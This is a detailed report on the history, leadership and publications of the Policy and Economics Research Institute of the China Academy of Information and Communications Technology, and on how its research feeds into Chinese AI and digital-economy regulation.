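# The CAICT Policy and Economics Research Institute: its history and its role advising China's industry ministry

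## The institute, its academy and the ministries it serves

The Policy and Economics Research Institute (政策与经济研究所) is the part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) that researches policy, economics and law. CAICT is a state research body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). English sources also call the institute the academy's "policy and economy research department". Chinese ministries draw on their own research bodies when they prepare rules, so the institute's work matters to anyone following Chinese AI policy. However, most of the public evidence concerns the academy as a whole, which also tests phones, writes technical standards and runs industry associations. English-language accounts rarely distinguish between the academy and the institute, so readers have to check which one each claim is about.

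### A public institution

In its English profile on the site of GSA, a mobile industry association, the academy dates its founding to 1957 and calls itself "a specialized think-tank for the government". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American policy institute, is justifiably cautious about the term and puts "think tank" in quotation marks in *Original Source*, its short note on the academy.

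The academy is a public institution (事业单位), a body that the state sets up to do research or provide services for a ministry without making it a government department. It can advise on binding rules but cannot issue them. Such a body's mandate can combine standing duties with any other work its parent assigns. For example, the Development Research Center of the State Council (DRC), a policy research body serving China's cabinet, says in *Information Center* (2026) that its centre of that name collects and analyses policy material, edits the DRC's research for submission, runs the DRC's websites, and takes on other tasks that the DRC's leading Party group assigns.

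The academy answers to MIIT and so is not an independent think tank, but it also has many other clients. Its *产品服务导册* (2021), a handbook of products and services, lists the government bodies it works with as MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency), the Ministry of Science and Technology, and local governments. Elsewhere the handbook mentions work for the central bank and the securities regulator. Companies also buy the academy's tests and advice.

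No published rule seems to set limits on what the academy may say in public. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile from a project that translates and explains Chinese technology policy, reported that senior academy figures write articles giving MIIT's view of an industry. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies comparable to the American and British AI safety institutes, says the same in wording so close that the two may not be independent. Academy papers can still be frank about risk. One from November 2023 on governing large AI models covers sexist stereotypes in model output, AI-assisted cyberattacks and humans losing control of AI systems, and ends with policy recommendations. Such a paper is probably compatible with the ministry's position at the time, and is weak evidence of what an outside critic would say.

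The largest gap in the public information about the academy is its funding. China sorts its public-service institutions into two categories. Category I bodies, such as the DRC's centre, are funded mainly by the state, while Category II bodies may earn part of their income. The academy's handbook does not give its category. Another public institution under MIIT, the China Academy of Industrial Internet (中国工业互联网研究院), publishes tables of income, spending and state appropriations in its 2026 budget. No equivalent for CAICT appears to be public.

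The academy's commercial work is much better documented. Its handbook covers 38 areas of business, from 5G to fraud prevention, and most of them include paid testing or consulting. The academy also has a company in Baoding that exists to turn its research into products and services, according to the employer description on the job site Zhaopin. Fees therefore probably make up a substantial part of the academy's income, but the share is unknown.

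### Four kinds of work

Of the academy's work, policy research is closest to the institute's own. The academy states in its handbook that since 2013 it had taken the lead in supporting the drafting of 17 national-level documents and 112 ministry documents. Nine of the national documents were State Council documents, and eight came from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. Of the ministry documents, 49 were issued jointly by several ministries. The Chinese phrase for the academy's role (牵头支撑起草) could cover anything from a background study to the text of the document itself, and the handbook is a brochure for prospective clients. The handbook also names none of the academy's internal institutes, so it is not evidence that the institute worked on any of the 129 documents.

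The academy also measures the size of industries. In August 2026 it put China's AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40 percent from the year before, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), the weekly bulletin of the National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security. Applications made up 55 percent of that total, and AI models and frameworks made up 7 percent.

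The academy's second line of work is standards. It drafted China's first industry standard for embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot or other physical body) with more than 40 other organisations, according to a March 2026 issue of *网信产业动态周报*. The standard sets a common framework for benchmark tests.

A standard of that kind creates demand for testing, which the academy also sells. Its testing and certification business is called China Telecommunication Technology Labs, or CTTL, which the Car Connectivity Consortium's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)* describes as the academy's "quality brand". Its services include the tests that telecoms equipment must pass before it can connect to Chinese networks. The academy has evaluated AI systems since 2018, and its Fangsheng platform now tests the output of large models for, among other things, gender bias, violent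 content and "public order and morality". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* says companies probably take part largely because a good score helps to sell a product. The academy claims in its handbook to be the only body in China that combines research, standards, trials, certification and industry promotion. This combination also gives it a commercial interest in the standards it helps to write.

Finally, the academy runs industry alliances. The most important one for AI is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a group of companies, universities and state bodies that the academy leads in practice. It had more than 500 members in 2021, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. The academy and the alliance often work together, for instance to collect examples of good practice in managing the risks of advanced AI, so *Chinese AISI Counterparts* covers both in a single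 chapter. An alliance lets the academy learn what companies would accept and spread voluntary commitments among them before (or instead of) binding rules.

In 2018 DigiChina described an academy under MIIT that published white papers, sat on standards committees and oversaw alliances, and all of this remains true. DigiChina's account of 5G is out of date. The academy was then a key technical certifier in trials whose third phase had just ended, and by 2021 it was already advertising work on 6G. In 2018 it was also among the outside technical organisations approved to take part in the state's cybersecurity reviews of network products. This was a large part of why New America's *Profile* (2018), the original publication of the DigiChina text, credited it with "significant regulatory roles". CAC and other agencies replaced the review rules in 2020 and again in 2022, so newer evidence is needed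 to establish whether the academy still has this role.

### The institute among the academy's units

The academy contains several research institutes besides the Policy and Economics Research Institute, and some of them also do policy work. The most important for AI is the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which has its own Department of Safety and Governance. Naying Hu, a member of that department, also heads the governance group of an AIIA committee on safety and security, according to the profile *Naying Hu* on the site of the AI Standards Hub, a British standards initiative.

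Guessing a report's authorship from its subject is therefore risky. In January 2026 the academy published *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a report on AI safety governance that builds on its earlier papers on trustworthy AI and AI governance. The cover names only the academy as the issuing body, and the topic would suit the policy institute, the AI institute or a joint team.

Other units have narrower fields. The Institute of Industrial Internet & Internet of Things, set up by the academy at the end of 2018, works on domain names, blockchain and the identifier systems that factories use to track parts and machines. A laboratory for evaluating AI technology has MIIT in its name but is part of the academy. An expert consulted for *Chinese AISI Counterparts* said it does technical implementation under the academy's management. DigiChina also listed an Internet Law Research Center in 2018.

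### Who does what in Chinese AI policy

The academy's parent ministry is not the main author of China's AI rules. The clearest recent account of the division of labour is Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy for Americans preparing an official dialogue on AI. He warns that turf wars within it are hard for outsiders to understand and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

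| Body | Role in AI policy, according to Sheehan |
|---|---|
| CAC | Lead author and enforcer of binding AI regulations, including those on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels for AI-generated content |
| NDRC | Informal coordinator across ministries since the debut of ChatGPT; leads the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy |
| MIIT | Leads on industrial uses of AI; co-signs CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them |

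MIIT does much of that technical work through subordinate bodies that set standards and carry out testing, evaluation and certification, and Sheehan names the academy as one of them. So a rule that lists CAC first can still rest partly on work done under MIIT. The Ministry of Science and Technology began the work on ethics reviews for science and technology, but MIIT took the lead when the rules became a final regulation in 2025.

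This arrangement is partly the result of a transfer of duties from MIIT to CAC in 2015. *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology 2022 Annual Budget* (2022), translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, includes MIIT's official list of functions. The ministry drafts laws and regulations for industry and telecommunications, and sets rules and technical standards. It gave CAC the job of promoting the use of information technology across the country and coordinating network information security. It kept the management of the internet industry, data security policy for telecoms and internet networks, and the security assessment of new technologies. The two bodies' subjects therefore overlap heavily. MIIT still has reason to employ specialists in internet law, and it kept the academy that houses them.

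NDRC's role is the least clear. China's leaders never made its coordinating role public, and Sheehan cannot confirm how it works. The strongest sign he offers is that NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023. The academy belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Sheehan understands to be under NDRC. China launched the association, a network of existing institutions, in 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

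Sheehan's account also helps check the academy's claims. The academy lists the State Council's 2017 AI development plan among the policies it supported, but Sheehan thinks the Ministry of Science and Technology was probably the plan's lead author. Both can be true, since a body can support a document that another body writes. The academy's claim to have supported a policy is therefore little evidence of who wrote it.

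CAC draws on MIIT's research bodies but also has its own technical arms in CNCERT, which coordinates responses to cybersecurity incidents, and TC260, a national standards committee. In 2018 academy experts sat on TC260's working groups, which let them work on matters under CAC's authority without going through the ministry.

### MIIT's other advisers

The academy's largest rival within its own ministry is the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), also a public institution directly under MIIT. In a recruitment notice, *中国电子信息产业发展研究院2025年博士后研究人员招聘公告* (2025), CCID reports that it has more than 2,600 staff and 19 research institutes in its think-tank arm, and that it controls 20 companies. It claims to have served more than 20 national ministries and commissions, and it handles the daily business of an advisory committee on national manufacturing strategy.

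CCID's work overlaps with the academy's at several points. In January 2026 its think-tank arm published an AI industry forecast, *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026), using MIIT's figures for the size of the industry. The same month Li Yun and two colleagues at CCID's institute for informatization and software wrote *加快平台聚“数”提“智”支撑制造业数智化转型升级* (2026), a newspaper commentary on a government action plan for industrial internet platforms, which ran under the heading "authoritative interpretation" (权威解读). Explaining a new policy to the public is an ordinary task for a ministry's research staff and does not prove that they drafted it.

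The closest counterpart to the Policy and Economics Research Institute is CCID's policy and regulation institute, which also serves as a legal service centre for MIIT. The ministry therefore has a second in-house source of advice even on legal questions, and CCID could have contributed as much as the academy to an MIIT rule that names no drafters.

There is a third body for the industrial internet, the China Academy of Industrial Internet. The central office that controls state staffing approved it on 1 November 2018, and its duties include research on strategy, policy and standards. CAICT set up its own institute for the same field within about two months.

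## Origins and leadership in official records and biographies

Few public records cover the institute's own history. The academy's history is easier to follow, partly because the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has published short biographies of academy staff over the years. These biographies are good evidence of who held which post at a given date, but weaker evidence of what a person achieved, since that person or their employer probably supplied the text.

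### The academy and its ministries

The academy's own profile gives its founding date as 1957, as does *China Academy of Information and Communication Technology*, a profile on GlobalAutoRegs, a site about vehicle regulation. The second profile is probably not an independent source, because it calls the academy a "specialized government think-tank", which is almost the academy's own phrase. There is no particular reason to doubt the date, but the academy seems to be the only source for it.

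China's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications already existed in 1957. Ryoji Nakagawa's *中国電気通信コモンキャリアにおける「官僚企業家」*, a study of the executives who run China's telecoms carriers, dates its creation to November 1949. The ministry seems the most likely first parent of the academy, but the connection is not established. By 2005 the academy belonged to the Ministry of Information Industry (MII). ITU's 2005 biography *Li Shan* places its subject at the "China Academy of Telecom Research of MII".

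China set up MIIT in March 2008. According to a country profile of Chinese telecoms regulation by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, this happened during a wider government reorganisation and was meant to speed up the merging of industrialisation with "informatisation", the spread of information technology through the economy. The new ministry was responsible for all of industry as well as telecoms. The academy was under MIIT by June 2014, according to ITU's *YU Xiaohui*, a biography of the academy's chief engineer at the time. The exact date of the transfer is not established, but it was probably in 2008.

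The change of ministry mattered for the academy's policy researchers because a ministry that also plans for manufacturing needs advice on a much wider range of subjects than a telecoms regulator does. A telecoms regulator needs advice on licences, prices and how carriers connect their networks, all of which China's telecoms regulations of 2000 cover.

### From CATR to CAICT

The academy was still called CATR in the June 2014 biography. In September 2016 it published *电信业转型发展白皮书* (2016), a white paper on the transformation of the telecoms industry, with its present name on the cover. The copyright notice has the present name followed in brackets by the old Chinese one, 工业和信息化部电信研究院 (roughly "MIIT's telecommunications research institute"). The academy therefore probably changed its name between those dates, but the exact year is not established.

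The 2016 date is the more reliable of the two because the academy itself printed the new name. A biography can easily include an outdated name for an employer. In October 2018, DigiChina noted that people in the industry still sometimes called the academy CATR.

The English versions of the old name also vary. ITU's 2005 biography uses "China Academy of Telecom Research", while DigiChina uses "Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research". A search for the institute's early staff could miss people unless it includes all of these names and the abbreviation.

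### When the institute began

The institute existed by 2017, when ITU's *Xin Yongfei* described Xin Yongfei (辛勇飞) as vice director of the academy's "policy and economy research department", one of the English versions of the institute's name. It is not established when the institute took its present name or which units came before it.

The 2005 biography of Li Shan describes her as an analyst in a unit called "Communications Information Research". Her job was to track telecoms regulators, carriers and equipment suppliers around the world, and she also studied wireless technologies, the market for mobile services and regulatory policy. ITU does not identify her unit as the institute's forerunner, though much of this is work that a policy and economics institute might do. The similarity is not enough to prove descent, because the academy has had several units with overlapping subjects at the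 same time, as its present division of AI work shows. The biography does establish that the academy was studying foreign telecoms regulation by 2005.

It is also unclear whether the Internet Law Research Center that DigiChina listed in 2018 was part of the institute, later joined it or remained separate, although the institute's remit now includes law.

### Xin Yongfei and the institute's directors

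Xin is the only leader of the institute whose post and date are both established. It is unclear who its directors were and when they served, whether Xin or Lu Chuncong (鲁春丛) was ever one of them, where either went next, and who leads the institute in 2026.

Xin's biography is still valuable, because it ties a named leader of the institute to particular national policies, which the academy's handbook does not do. ITU credits Xin with many research projects for NDRC and MIIT, and with taking part in policymaking on three subjects:

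- Made in China 2025, the 2015 plan to upgrade Chinese manufacturing
- Internet Plus, a plan from the same year to spread the use of the internet through other industries
- the integration of manufacturing with the internet

The State Council issued its main documents on these subjects in 2015 and 2016. The handbook's count of national-level documents may include some of them, though neither ITU nor the handbook confirms this.

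It is also unclear what Xin did, since the biography's phrase, "participated in the policy making area", is as vague as the handbook's wording. The projects for NDRC are more informative because they show that at least one of the institute's leaders worked for both the academy's own ministry and a second powerful agency. ITU does not give the projects' titles or explain what NDRC did with the results.

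In 2017 Xin also sat on an expert advisory group on communications business and management, which belonged to MIIT's Communications Science and Technology Committee; an advisory group on internet applications; and a committee on equipment manufacturing at the China Institute of Communications. These seats suggest that he specialised in industrial policy more than in law, as do his listed research fields: the information and communications industry, policy for high-tech industries, and the integration of informatisation with industrialisation. China created MIIT in 2008 to pursue that integration.

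### From telephone carriers to AI

Together, these records show the academy's policy work moving away from traditional telecoms. In 2005 Li Shan was following foreign carriers and technologies such as WiMAX, an early form of wireless broadband. By 2017 Xin was working on how factories use the internet.

The 2016 white paper falls between the two. It covers carriers, but focuses on how they can make money when customers use internet services instead of paying for calls. The academy argued that this shift first slows carriers' revenue growth, because cheap data replaces profitable calls, and that growth steadies once data makes up about 30 percent of revenue, provided data revenue is also rising very quickly. It judged that Japan passed this point in 2007 and the United States in 2009, and that China reached 32 percent at the end of 2015. It expected Chinese carriers' revenue to grow by 2 to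 6 percent a year over the next three to five years, and looked to cloud computing, big data and connected devices for new income.

The paper also shows how the academy writes publicly about its own ministry. It treats government regulation as one of five influences on carriers' revenue, along with household spending, demand for data, free Wi-Fi and the carriers' own competence. It rates the effect of regulation in China as neutral because different policies have opposing effects and their combined effect is hard to measure. It ends with policy advice to the government. This is the kind of economic and policy research that the institute's name describes, but the academy issued the paper, so it cannot be credited to the institute.

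Some academy researchers were already writing about AI by then. The profile *Ping Lu* on the site of CoMSES Net, a network for researchers who build computer models, lists a 2017 history of AI development in China by Lu Ping, an associate research fellow at the academy. Lu studies how AI and other digital technologies affect economic growth, policy and social ethics. The profile does not list Lu as a member of the institute.

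The institute's turn to AI is clearest in September 2026, when it published a report under its present Chinese name on digital inclusion in the age of AI, according to Yicai's *中国信通院政经所发布《数字包容发展研究报告（2026年）》* (2026). The report argues that AI poses a greater challenge to inclusive development than earlier technologies did, because it spreads faster and acts on human cognition itself. Xin's 2017 biography does not mention AI, but it covers the interests of only one deputy director, and some of his colleagues may already have been working on AI. The evidence for the turn is therefore strong, but it does not establish when the turn began.

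### The academy's presidents

The careers of the academy's presidents are better documented than those of the institute's directors. ITU's *Mr Zemin Yang* (2012) describes an engineer who rose to become vice president and then president of CATR. By then Yang was secretary-general of the China Communications Standards Association, an industry standards body, and he remained a counsellor to the academy.

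Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖), who was chief engineer in 2014, later became president of CAICT. ITU credited him in 2014 with more than 23 years of research experience, including policy research and industry planning, but did not name the units he had worked in. He had recently worked on broadband planning, the mobile internet, connected devices and smart cities. He was still president on 24 July 2026, when he presented a collection of case studies at a meeting that MIIT held in Chengdu for the Asia-Pacific economies, as National Business Daily reported in *中国信通院院长余晓晖* (2026). Several of the cases concerned AI, including one about a cloud service that gives small Indonesian companies cheap access to computing power.

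Two months later Yu moved to MIIT as a vice minister. The State Council's appointment became public on 20 September 2026, according to *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026), a report by the telecoms news site C114. Three days later he opened a communications industry exhibition in Beijing on the ministry's behalf. He told the industry to prepare for AI to transform communications networks, and called for more computing capacity and low-orbit satellite internet, as Xinhua reported in *工业和信息化部* (2026). It is unclear who succeeded him at the academy.

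Moves of this kind are common in Chinese telecoms. Nakagawa found that the heads of the state-owned carriers moved between companies, and sometimes into important government posts, much as officials transfer between departments. Yu's promotion fits this pattern, although the academy is not a carrier.

Yu, now a vice minister at MIIT, knows the academy's staff and what its institutes can do. This probably makes it easier for academy research, including the institute's, to reach the ministry's leaders and be considered. However, the appointment notice doesn't show whether Yu asks the institute for advice or follows it. Similarly, Xin's biography lists him as a member of an MIIT advisory group in 2017 but doesn't show what he argued there or whether he persuaded anyone.

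## What the institute's publications show about its mandate

The academy does not appear to have published a statement of the institute's duties. The closest thing is its 2021 handbook, which lists policy, economics and law among the academy's research fields, but not the unit that covers each. The reports published under the institute's name are therefore the best evidence of what it does. They cover AI regulation, copyright, economic policy and the use of AI in government, so its remit is somewhat wider than its name suggests.

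### How to read a cover

The academy's reports usually name the issuing unit on the cover, which is the most useful place to look. They usually also have a copyright notice, but it is little help because it can assign the rights to the academy even when the cover names an institute. A contact page at the back usually gives the unit that answers questions about the report, and that unit probably also led the work.

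Some CAICT reports name the institute on their covers, including a September 2024 report on "new quality productive forces", the Chinese leadership's term for growth driven by new technology. Others name a different unit, even on subjects that would suit a policy institute. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a December report on AI risk governance, came from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. *人工智能伦理治理研究报告(2023 年)* (2023), on the governance of AI ethics, came from two CAICT centres, one for intellectual property and innovation and one for science and technology ethics.

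The academy's numbered reports name only the academy on their covers, not the institute that wrote them, but their contents sometimes give a clue. No. 202510, the January 2026 report on AI safety governance, builds on the AI institute's 2024 risk report and uses that institute's test results, so the AI institute was probably involved. In those tests, the rate of hallucination (false or unfounded output) was above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for models that also handle images or other media.

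The same report draws on the academy's *AI Governance Blue Book* of 2024. It is unclear which unit wrote the Blue Book, so its proposals cannot be credited to the institute. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* lists MIIT as its author and the academy as its publisher. Naming MIIT as the author is probably a mistake, since the academy calls the Blue Book its own earlier research. The citation shows how easily foreign readers can mistake an academy paper for a ministry statement.

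### The institute's reports on AI

The policy institute's most detailed known work on AI is *大模型治理蓝皮报告（2023 年）*, the November 2023 paper on governing large AI models. The cover lists the policy institute and an algorithm security laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. The contact page lists only the policy institute, which suggests that it led the project. The laboratory probably supplied some of the technical material, since the chapter on detecting AI-generated text presents a tool that the Institute of Computing Technology developed.

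The paper mainly argues that regulators cannot rely on approving a model once, before its release, because models change quickly, their workings are opaque, and responsibility for failures is hard to assign. The institute and the laboratory instead favour "agile governance", in which regulators set general principles, stay in close contact with companies and adjust the detailed rules as they learn. Companies could correct low-risk problems themselves.

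Much of the paper describes how China was already regulating large models at three stages:

- **Before release:** Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with CAC. By November 2023 CAC had published 151 filing numbers for deep synthesis algorithms (those that generate or alter content), 100 of them for generative AI.
- **Before and during operation:** The same companies must carry out security assessments, which focus mainly on the risks of the content that a service produces.
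- **After content is in circulation:** Watermarks and detection tools can help to trace where it came from.

The paper acknowledges weaknesses in the second and third stages. Chinese organisations were testing models against too many different standards, and inflated leaderboard scores were a serious problem. One unnamed model came tenth in one ranking and near the top of another. Watermarks worked mainly for images and video, and OpenAI's detector caught only 26 percent of AI-written text.

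The last chapter makes recommendations to the government. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for his newsletter ChinAI, put it into English in CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* (2023). The most concrete proposals are to:

- move ahead with a national AI law
- add an exception for text and data mining to the Copyright Law
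- run supervised trials ("regulatory sandboxes") in fields such as media, education and medicine, and use the results to sort large models by risk
- build a national platform for testing models, along with official datasets for training and testing them
- set qualification requirements for outside evaluators and review them every year
- reduce or waive liability for companies that comply well, and favour companies with good governance records in public procurement
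- set up an intergovernmental body to assess AI's risks and effects, and help developing countries pay for the technology

The copyright proposal is the most fully argued. China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, and large-scale machine learning does not fit any of them, so a company that trains a model on unlicensed works risks infringing copyright. The paper warns that developers may move to countries with looser rules, such as Japan, and that those who stay may train on smaller and more biased collections of text. It adds that high licence fees would help the richest companies shut out competitors. These arguments are reasonable but mostly concern developers and their users. The paper accepts that copyright needs protection but does not propose any payment to the people whose works are used.

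The problems with testing are real, but the proposed national platform and formal market for outside evaluators would probably also bring CAICT more testing business. CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences list CAICT's platform for assessing model safety among the existing efforts.

The following month the institute and the academy's Industry and Planning Research Institute published a report on the use of large models in government. The preface to CAICT's *数字时代治理现代化研究报告(2023 年)* (2023) argues that government is a good market for generative AI because officials spend so much time writing and dealing with the public. The report counts 18 countries or regions already using large models in government, and cites a consultancy's forecast that full use would cut the operating costs of public services by 1.8 percent.

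CSET's summary of its English edition of CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023) is much less favourable. It notes that the report lists more than 50 large models in use by Chinese provincial and local governments. CSET accepts that these could improve public services, but says many of the governments want to detect and suppress social disturbances early. It interprets this as AI strengthening state surveillance, while the institute presents the technology mainly as a way to make government more efficient.

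Reports like these are good evidence of what the institute studied and argued publicly, and when, but not of what it told ministries privately or whether anyone acted on its advice. Even a close match between a proposal and a later rule is weak evidence of influence. In November 2023, for example, the institute and the laboratory called for a common standard for recognising labels on AI-generated content, and in March 2025 China issued new labelling rules. But the 2023 paper also describes labelling requirements already in force, so regulators may have developed the later rules without the institute's help.

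Of the two English translations, Ding's calls the institute the "Institute of Policy and Economics", and CSET's calls it the "Policy and Economy Institute".

### Legal research

The November 2023 paper discusses copyright, personal data and the case for an AI law at length, so the institute does work on legal questions. It is less clear how much of the academy's earlier legal research came from the institute.

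Much of that research probably came from the academy's Internet Law Research Center. According to an author profile on the bookseller Porchlight Books' website, the center studies law and policy for communications, the internet and big data, as well as international rules and market opening under the World Trade Organization. These subjects overlap with the institute's, but the profile lists it as a center of the academy, and no public source appears to place it inside the institute.

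The authorship of the academy's Internet Law White Papers is also unclear. CAICT's *互联网法律白皮书（2018 年）* (2018) builds on a 2017 edition and reviews a year of internet legislation in China and abroad. It reports that governments were strengthening personal data protection, refining rules on cross-border data transfers and demanding more control over online content. It recommends that China also adjust its laws to keep up with the digital economy. The subject makes the center the most likely author, but the 2018 cover names only the academy.

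### The size of the digital economy

The academy is also known for estimating the size of China's digital economy, a subject it has reported on for 11 years in a row. It is not confirmed that the policy institute compiles the figure, though the work would suit it. The covers of the latest edition, *中国数字经济发展研究报告* (2026), and an English edition, *Digital Economy Development in China (2020)*, name only the academy. The latest edition also uses the academy's tests of AI models and its phone shipment data, so several units may have contributed.

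The academy defines the digital economy broadly. Its definition covers digital industries, such as telecoms, electronics, software and internet services, and the extra output and efficiency that all other industries gain from using digital technology. It also covers digital governance and the creation of value from data, but the headline total seems to include only the first two parts. For 2022, the academy added 9.2 trillion yuan from digital industries to 41 trillion from the rest of the economy, for a total of 50.2 trillion, or 41.5 percent of GDP. For 2024, it reports 59.2 trillion, or 43.8 percent.

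Other estimates are much lower. The government's measure covers only the "core industries" of the digital economy, which made up 7.8 percent of GDP in 2020. It aimed to raise this to 10 percent by 2025, according to *14th Five Year Plan for the Development of Digital Economy*, a summary of the plan by the UN's environment agency. A think tank at Peking University puts the digital economy at 34.4 trillion yuan in 2025, or 24.5 percent of GDP. That is about 25 trillion yuan less than the academy's figure for the year before.

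Almost all of the gap between the academy's percentage and the government's comes from the 41 trillion yuan that the academy attributes to digital technology in other industries. The academy's figure for digital industries alone, 9.2 trillion yuan, was about 7.6 percent of GDP in 2022, close to the government's 7.8 percent in 2020. The comparison is approximate because the years differ and the lists of industries may not match exactly.

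This part of the total is difficult to measure. Suppose a car factory starts using new software to plan production and then makes more cars. The extra cars are easy to count, but the factory may also have hired better managers or bought new machines that year. To isolate the software's effect, a researcher has to estimate how many cars the factory would have made without it. The academy has to do this for the whole economy, so its total depends heavily on its assumptions. If the true contribution in 2022 was half of the academy's estimate, the digital economy would have been 29.7 trillion yuan, or about 25 percent of GDP. This is close to the Peking University share, although the think tank may have used a different method.

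The broad measure is useful because Chinese policy aims to spread digital technology through factories, farms and services, and a count of core industries would miss most of the results. If the academy keeps its method constant, the measure can also show whether this spread is speeding up or slowing down. It is much less suitable for comparing China with countries that use a narrower definition. The academy states that, unless marked otherwise, its digital economy estimates are academic research and do not represent government data.

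The academy's different totals are also easy to confuse. The latest edition puts the revenue of digital industries at 35.5 trillion yuan in 2024, nearly four times the 9.2 trillion used in the 2022 calculation. Most of the difference is probably because revenue includes the cost of parts and services bought from other companies, which GDP leaves out. Dividing revenue by GDP would therefore greatly exaggerate the industries' share.

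The academy uses the report to argue that digitisation is profitable. It sorts industries by how much they spend on digital technology, and finds that direct costs take up 72 percent of revenue in the most digitised group, 78 percent in the middle group and 82 percent in the least digitised. But profits equal 7.3 percent of costs in the middle group and 9.1 percent in the least digitised. The academy attributes this to volatile commodity prices, and when it excludes producers of raw materials, the middle group has the higher ratio. Even then, a comparison between industries is weak evidence that digital spending makes a company more profitable, because the most digitised group includes finance and software, which have low direct costs for other reasons.

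## How research reaches the ministries that write the rules

Researchers at the academy can influence regulation by doing commissioned projects, sitting on ministries' expert groups, helping to draft rules, explaining new rules to the public, and running standards or certification schemes that test a requirement before it becomes law. There is direct evidence that institute staff have done commissioned projects and sat on expert groups. Most of the other evidence concerns the academy as a whole, and a different unit probably did the work in the best-documented case.

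### The channels of advice

**Commissioned projects.** ITU credits Xin Yongfei, the institute's deputy director in 2017, with research projects for NDRC and MIIT. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) studied the country's first two major AI regulations and found that CAC also commissions reports when it prepares AI rules. He does not list the organisations that wrote those reports.

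**Expert groups.** Xin also sat on an MIIT advisory group on communications business and management. A seat like this probably lets a researcher comment on questions the ministry never commissioned anyone to study, but the group's advice is not public.

CAC has long experience controlling online content but less in-house knowledge of the technical and legal details of AI, so it relies heavily on outsiders when drafting AI regulations. Sheehan reports that it may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Some offer only general ideas, while others write parts of the text. CAC sometimes sets up a formal drafting group, and it does not always publish the members' names. The choice of experts also depends on which of CAC's dozen or more bureaus is in charge, because a bureau's head may already have a preferred network.

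In an earlier paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Sheehan wrote that CAC often uses scholars from think tanks under MIIT or the Ministry of Science and Technology to write its drafts. The academy is an obvious source of such scholars, but he does not name any academy employee who drafted a provision. No public source appears to show that a member of the institute served on a drafting team.

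Published explanations include the articles DigiChina noted, in which senior academy figures give MIIT's view of an industry, and CCID's January 2026 commentary on the industrial internet plan. These explanations come too late to change a rule's text, but they can affect how companies apply it, especially when the wording is vague.

**Standards and certification.** The academy and the AIIA, an industry alliance it leads, certify many kinds of AI product, from deep learning software to facial-recognition turnstiles. A certificate does not fully protect a company from legal trouble, but it helps sell the product and gives the company a sense of where regulation is heading, as Sheehan explains. Certification also lets the regulator see whether companies can meet a requirement before making it compulsory.

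### The 2019 committee

The best example of certification preceding law began with worries about recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. From late 2016, Party newspapers attacked the news app Toutiao, which used an algorithm instead of editors to choose what each reader saw. In April 2018, CAC made app stores block downloads of the app for three weeks. In February 2019, a viral video in which an internet user had swapped one actress's face for another's drew attention to deepfakes.

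In early 2019 CAC had the AIIA create a Cyberspace Technical Committee (网信技术委员会) to study AI's role in online content. The academy led it, in partnership with Zhejiang University and an information institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Sheehan reconstructs its first year mainly from a slide deck that appeared on the AIIA's website in 2020. The committee held workshops with academics, think tanks and large platform companies, and worked on three subjects:

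- **Recommendation algorithms:** It drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for algorithms that recommend news or financial content. By 2020 the AIIA was offering an official certification for news recommendation systems.
- **Deepfakes:** In January 2020 it began asking companies for descriptions of software that creates or detects deepfakes, along with their recommendations. It also started on methods for evaluating detection tools and built a prototype system for managing fabricated video, about which little is known.
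- **Content security:** It worked on tools and standards for using AI to find illegal or harmful content. This was meant to help with enforcement, not to produce new rules.

The committee's head was Shi Lin, whom Sheehan describes only as a director at CAICT, so Shi Lin's unit is uncertain. Since September 2023 Shi Lin has led the AIIA's committee on safety and security governance, and Naying Hu, who heads that committee's governance group, works in the academy's AI institute, according to the AI Standards Hub. Shi Lin therefore seems more likely to belong to the AI institute than to the policy institute, but colleagues on an alliance committee can come from different units. There is not enough evidence to credit the policy institute with the 2019 work.

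### From the committee to binding rules

CAC issued rules on online audio and video in November 2019, before the committee had finished. They banned using deep learning to make fake news and required conspicuous labels on false material. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hurried response to Zao, a face-swapping app that had become hugely popular that August. In December CAC issued broader rules on online content, which told platforms to promote "positive" information and respect users' right to choose.

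A year later, the Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the internet issues that needed legislation. CAC then prepared a separate regulation on each:

| | Recommendation algorithms | Deep synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 |
| Signed | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 |
| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Signatories of the final text | CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation | CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security |

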